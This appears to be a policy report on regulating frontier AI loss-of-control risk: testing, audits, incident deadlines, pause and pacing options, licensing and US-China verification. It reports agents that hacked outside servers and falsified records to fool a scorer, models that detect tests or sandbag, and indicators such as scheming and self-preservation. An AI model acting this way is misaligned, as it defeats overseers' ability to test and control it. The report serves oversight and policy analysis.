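Assessors look for three kinds of evidence. Capability tests show what a model could do, such as hack into a network, copy itself to another server or carry out AI research. If a model clearly can't do any of these things, its tendencies matter much less. For a more capable model, assessors also need to know how often it misbehaves when it has the chance. The tendencies the Code lists include resisting changes to its goals, breaking the law and "colluding" with other AI systems. Finally, assessors test whether safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes work when a person or the model itself tries to defeat them.

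*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls loss-of-control assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can now measure some component abilities, including self-replication and resistance to shutdown. But the results depend on the tools, time and money that testers give the model, and a score on one ability does not show what a model could do by combining them all.

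Safeguards are also hard to certify. The Singapore document cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems. Testers may not find the worst behaviour a model is capable of.

A perfect test record doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that runs a million similar tasks a day would have about 10,000 such cases daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

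That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it detects 95% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. Running more tests would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

According to the Singapore document, Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The EU Code requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, including by deliberately underperforming. Testers can remove clues that reveal a test, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or watch for suspicious behaviour during the test. None of these methods can yet guarantee that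 a model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

### Who checks the developers

The EU Code requires qualified outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model. The outside evaluators should have enough time (the Code suggests 20 working days for most tests) and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could become important because few organisations do this work.

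The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that in late 2025 the European Commission awarded contracts to METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a US company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The work includes building tools to help officials judge the risks from powerful models, and spotting signs that a model might evade human oversight. This gives the AI Office expertise that does not depend on what a developer chooses to report. However, METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.

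Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. California's developers have to describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved. A draft of California's law would have required independent audits, starting in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow, but the legislature removed the requirement. New York also dropped an audit requirement and whistleblower protections from its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

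The White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

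The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Board reviews also have a January deadline, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

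The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, whether they can publish it, and what happens if a company rejects their findings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers, although Congress did not design them for AI. It can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to produce evidence. In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards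 and privacy policies.

Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and disclosed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to the design of its models. The inquiry could reveal whether companies kept their public safety promises, but it is less suited to deciding how safe a model should be, because a company can keep its promises and describe its product honestly even if the product is dangerous.

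The UK's AISI has a good deal of technical expertise but no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It depends on companies to cooperate, which probably makes early access easier to negotiate but means it can do little if a company refuses.

### Reporting incidents

The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm in the EU and mainly on the state in the US.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
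|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
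| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and California's runs from when the company discovers the incident. New York's runs from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a comparable deadline for frontier AI developers.

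In both states, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, with one exception. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, at least for the publicly available model that took part. The case is less clear in California because nobody was reported hurt. Some agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, but a lawyer could argue about whether a scorer counts as monitoring and whether the false records made a catastrophe more likely.

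Shorter deadlines would only partly have solved the problem in the Medicare case. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell the Australian government after it noticed the breach. A five-day deadline would have cut most of that delay, but not the two months before OpenAI noticed. The EU Code addresses that earlier delay more directly by requiring companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, since evidence may otherwise be lost. It also requires a root cause analysis, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

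The public will see little of this, because incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws. California's first yearly summary, which will combine incidents and leave out names, is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

### Preparing for an emergency

An incident report is useful only if its recipient knows how to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments had no common framework for recognising a loss of control. Companies' safety frameworks also had no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection are necessary, but they may not contain a system that has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

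The study recommends that governments agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and consider mandatory reporting. It also recommends that developers write procedures for escalating an incident, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. The EU and California have since introduced mandatory reporting, but a reporting deadline does not establish who may order a shutdown or how a government would reach the operators of every data centre involved.

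The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants work through an invented crisis, and found that policymakers knew little about what a loss of control could involve. It proposes monitoring the danger as intelligence agencies monitor the risk of an attack, with seven indicators:

- *scheming*, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals
- *manipulation* of vulnerable users or operators
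- *deception*
- *self-preservation*, such as avoiding shutdown
- *unauthorised acquisition of resources*
- *goal misgeneralisation*, as with the game-playing agent that ran past the coin
- *drift*, in which good behaviour weakens over time.

These indicators feed into a warning scale. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of them. At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated ones. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

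The July attack would be hard to place on this scale, which depends on tests staying separate from the real world. The agents were in a test, which suggests Level 1. But they also gained access to outside servers, falsified records and pursued a passing score instead of the intended task. These are three indicators in one case, which fits Level 4. The scale would also be more useful if each level required a particular action, such as notifying other developers or suspending certain runs.

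As a more immediate precaution, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research advise limiting where companies use AI, which tools it can reach and what it may do with them, because nobody knows which abilities would make a loss of control possible. For example, an agent that summarises reports about a power grid does not need access to the grid's controls. These limits can reduce the damage if a model's tests were misleading, though Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced system might persuade people to give it more access.

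### Whether regulators weigh costs and benefits

No regulator appears to have published a cost-benefit assessment that includes loss of control. The European Commission assessed the AI Act's likely costs and benefits in 2021, before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models. US federal agencies normally analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, but this practice doesn't cover the US accord because it is voluntary. The UK has no frontier AI law to assess.

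The EU Code relies instead on proportionality, which means that companies should examine larger risks more closely, and on the precautionary principle, which applies where the science doesn't yet allow a full assessment. Companies estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the test of whether a risk is acceptable does not mention the model's benefits. California's legislature declared that AI policy should balance benefits against material risks, then set fixed thresholds without publishing a calculation of that balance in the law. New York may be the first to go further, because its state agencies generally have to describe the costs and benefits of the regulations they propose.

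In a 2025 podcast remark quoted by The Irish Times, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, expected most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner was not worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation. In Jones's launch model, a 1% risk is worth taking for 10% growth, even with γ at 3. But the alternative in that model is never having AI, whereas Barnes was considering a delay. Delay gives up much less, so it can be the better choice even when the risk is too small to justify giving up AI altogether.

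Regulators could make some progress without agreeing on the probability of disaster. When US agencies cannot estimate a rule's benefits, federal guidance suggests a break-even analysis, a calculation of how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. Suppose testing and reporting rules cost the industry $1 billion a year. To pay for themselves, they would have to prevent one disaster a year at California's $1 billion threshold, or lower the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000. Officials would still have to judge whether better tests could achieve that, but they would not first have to settle whether the total risk is 0.1% or 10%.

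## Rules that would slow or stop development

The rules now in force require companies to test their models and report problems, but mostly let each company decide how fast to develop them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked for a way to change that by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signatories had passed 1,300 a week later, when Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed the statement (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*).

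The statement's signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety research and institutions can catch up. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement specifies no speed, date or penalty, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

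In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is good evidence that such agents would misbehave, but weaker evidence for his timetable, because the agents depended on OpenAI's own computers.

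Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel dated 30 November, proposes legislation that would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

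The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan uses, wants to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful development will turn out well. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take.

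### Four ways to slow a company

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing on a pause themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore assumes that the federal government would enforce the limits. The group drafted its four options in about a week and calls them tentative.

| Option | Example | What a regulator must observe | What could defeat it |
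|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Companies stockpile training data and make models cheaper to run, then leap ahead afterwards |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its compute, and what it publishes | Customers generate training data and sell it back, or safety work also improves capabilities |
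| Lag | AI research may use only models that are at least nine months old | Which models staff use, and which tasks count as AI research | Staff pass off AI research as ordinary coding or use exemptions for safety work |
| Risk cap | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself, through outside assessors | Assessors make mistakes, companies put pressure on them, or officials play favourites |

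The pause is the easiest rule to enforce, and the group sees it as a stopgap. The group also proposes minimum shares of compute for safety research. Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, a company would have to publish everything it did with its safety compute. If it used that compute to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. However, companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group would start with a 5% share and raise it once the system worked.

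In the group's example, companies would have 5% of their compute left for capability research. Dean and Larsen thought that robust audits could limit errors to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company could use 11% for capability research without auditors noticing. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, this company would advance almost 50% faster than it would with 5%.

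The nine-month lag slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most. Someone who doubts that AI can rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow development only a little. The rule would also keep the newest model from sabotaging the training of its successor during those nine months.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if regulators can carry it out well, because a company could go faster by finding a safer method. But 1% a month is a high limit. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group compares the cap with the US aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Per hour, the AI cap allows about 14,000 times as much risk. The assessors would also have to agree on a risk estimate, and experts'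 estimates differ so widely that a company could pass or fail depending on whom the government asked.

### Limiting both danger and delay

A government that caps the danger may also want to promise that companies will not fall too far behind foreign rivals. Gan asks whether it can do both. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the final model surpasses top human experts. The government allows 12 months of delay, so development may take at most 30 months. Gan's minimum of about 17 months for safety research comes from four steps:

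1. Without any safety research, the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94%.
2. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The hazard must therefore fall about 57-fold.
3. A 57-fold reduction is 5.8 halvings, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is about 57.
4. At 2.9 months per halving, with all compute on safety research, the whole reduction takes about 17 months.

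The time needed is at least ln(h/c)/(0.236a) months, where h is the final model's hazard rate, c is the cap and a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumption. If a is 1, the minimum is 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If a is below 0.57, the minimum exceeds 30 months, and no rule could meet both the cap and the 30-month limit.

This is only a minimum, because a company that spends everything on safety makes no progress towards the final model. Under Gan's solution, "learn, then replay", the company stops improving its models for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the company now has four times as much as when it stopped. Development work that would have taken half its compute now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to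 safety until the final model is ready.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year value of services lost | Two-year value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% | All |
| Same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% | All |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

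Gan's main comparison is between 8% and 75%, but the 8% figure is based on less productive research. With the same productivity in both cases, the risk falls to 2%. At 69%, the strict policy barely stays under the cap. Between 57% and 69%, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

The 13% loss sounds modest because customers receive far more in later years, when companies have more chips and better models. Under the strict policy, customers would get nothing for 30 months. The policy would be very hard to carry out, since companies without customers would need someone else to pay for their chips, but Gan assumes that their compute keeps doubling.

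Gan again relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements for the main inputs, none of which is measured. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and everything else, including the cap, stayed the same, the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17 months to about 10.5. At 5%, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers, it would be about three months.

The plan also relies on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as models improved, the strict policy would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. That loss could be a reason to wait and study stronger models, but pausing early adds little risk in a related example where half the knowledge is lost and research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best time to start a year's pause in that example is only about nine months in,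 which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate start. Waiting too long could be much worse, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

Fixed rules such as a pause or minimum shares have predictable dates, but their effect on risk depends on how well safety research works. Under a risk cap, the dates depend on this instead. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, one version of the cap delays development by 25 months. Gan also tested ten assumptions about how safety research works. An early pause that moved capability research's compute to safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points, and minimum shares lowered it by 15 to 71. The lag sometimes raised the risk by up to 12 points and the cap by up to 24, because both can cause delays late in development, when dangerous models already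 exist.

### Licences and court orders

Any limit on AI development needs legal force. Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model until an agency approves it. If the government instead has the power to block models, a company may go ahead unless the government stops it.

The difference between requiring a license and requiring the government to prove danger in court matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the best estimate is that a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agency that licensed only models with a risk below 1% would refuse it, but a court that required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not would allow it.

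Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. It would let federal law override state law only on the safety functions the federal law covers.

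Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was less restrictive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the section on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that section.

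"Imminent" is a demanding standard for loss of control. A model could be dangerous mainly because it will help to build a more capable successor over the next six months, and a judge might reasonably decide that this danger is not imminent. Blocking deployment might also come too late if a company was already using the model for its own research. And if evaluators don't need a licence, the government can't stop one that is too lenient by revoking it.

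A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would create something close to licensing. It would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Companies that violated this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Courts offer protection against abuse. An official could use a licence to hold back a company that had displeased the president, whereas a judge would ask for evidence. As a compromise, an agency could be allowed to order a short halt but have to justify a longer one in court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can similarly suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days.

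Congress has not passed either kind of rule. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may try to pass one, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Without Trump's support, a bill would probably need a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### Foreign rivals and verification

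A US law would not bind Chinese companies. In August, the AI Futures Project put the US lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would slow down too if American companies did. American companies are also poorly protected against state-backed theft, so if they raced ahead, China might obtain their best models soon afterwards. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security could lengthen the lead.

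The group's fallback is for the US to speed up again if China is about to overtake it. That requires officials to judge China's progress accurately, including on models it has not released. It also limits the time the US could gain by acting alone to about a year, which is the low end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants and far less than Lifland thinks necessary.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in AI models would bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the US would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a good reply to the view that winning the race is safe in itself, though it does not show that losing would be harmless.

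An international agreement could delay development for much longer. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the plan's central idea as a temporary pause in frontier research by the US and China. Each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity, but outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. Within one country, auditors with access to a company's systems can inspect its records, and staff can report cheating. But a government that wanted to cheat could tamper with the hardware or build a secret data centre. Inspectors might therefore need network taps, which monitor traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires much more of this traffic than answering customers'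 questions. The AI Futures Project thinks such tools need to be developed quickly. Without them, countries that wanted an immediate pause might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

Bostrom warns that progress could jump if an agreement collapsed. In Gan's scenario, capability research resumes at twice its earlier speed after a year's pause.

The US and China have agreed on much less than this. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and announced a dialogue on AI. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military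 SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. A hotline would help if an AI system escaped across borders, but neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's data centres.

### Who would gain from the rules

Critics suspect that the companies asking for rules want protection from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. It objects especially to restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

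The concern has a sound economic basis, because complying with rules often costs small companies nearly as much as large ones. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% at a company with $500 million. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York do.

How a limit on the speed of AI development affects competition depends on which companies it covers. If only the most advanced companies had to pause, they would lose most, because their rivals could catch up. If every company had to stop where it was, the leaders would keep their lead. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would therefore be harder to dismiss as a favour to Anthropic or OpenAI.

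Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, similarly call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. These are good reasons for public officials to set the pace, but they don't settle whether it should be slower.

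### Benefits and the abuse of power

A slower pace would also delay new medicines and economic growth. IFP, a US think tank, therefore proposes that limits apply only if automated AI research passes a threshold that regulators set in advance. Companies would then have an incentive to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to other work, such as serving customers and finding new uses for existing models. If the danger never appeared, the policy would delay very little. The difficulty is setting the threshold low enough to act in time, especially if models can hide their abilities in tests.

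Some of AI's benefits would continue even during a strict pause. Companies and hospitals take years to make full use of a new technology, as Narayanan argues, so they could keep finding uses for existing models. People would lose more the longer the pause lasted, most of all those waiting for a cure that only a better model could find.

Rules strong enough to stop an AI company would also give officials power over a very valuable technology. The AI Futures Project admits that its preferred risk cap is the easiest option to abuse, since an assessor's judgement could hide a political motive. A company could bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute limit, but that would be easier to expose because the same limit would apply to everyone. This is a strong reason to start with simple compute limits, even though they measure danger more crudely. The government's own AI projects would need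 limits too, or companies could continue the riskiest research under a military contract.
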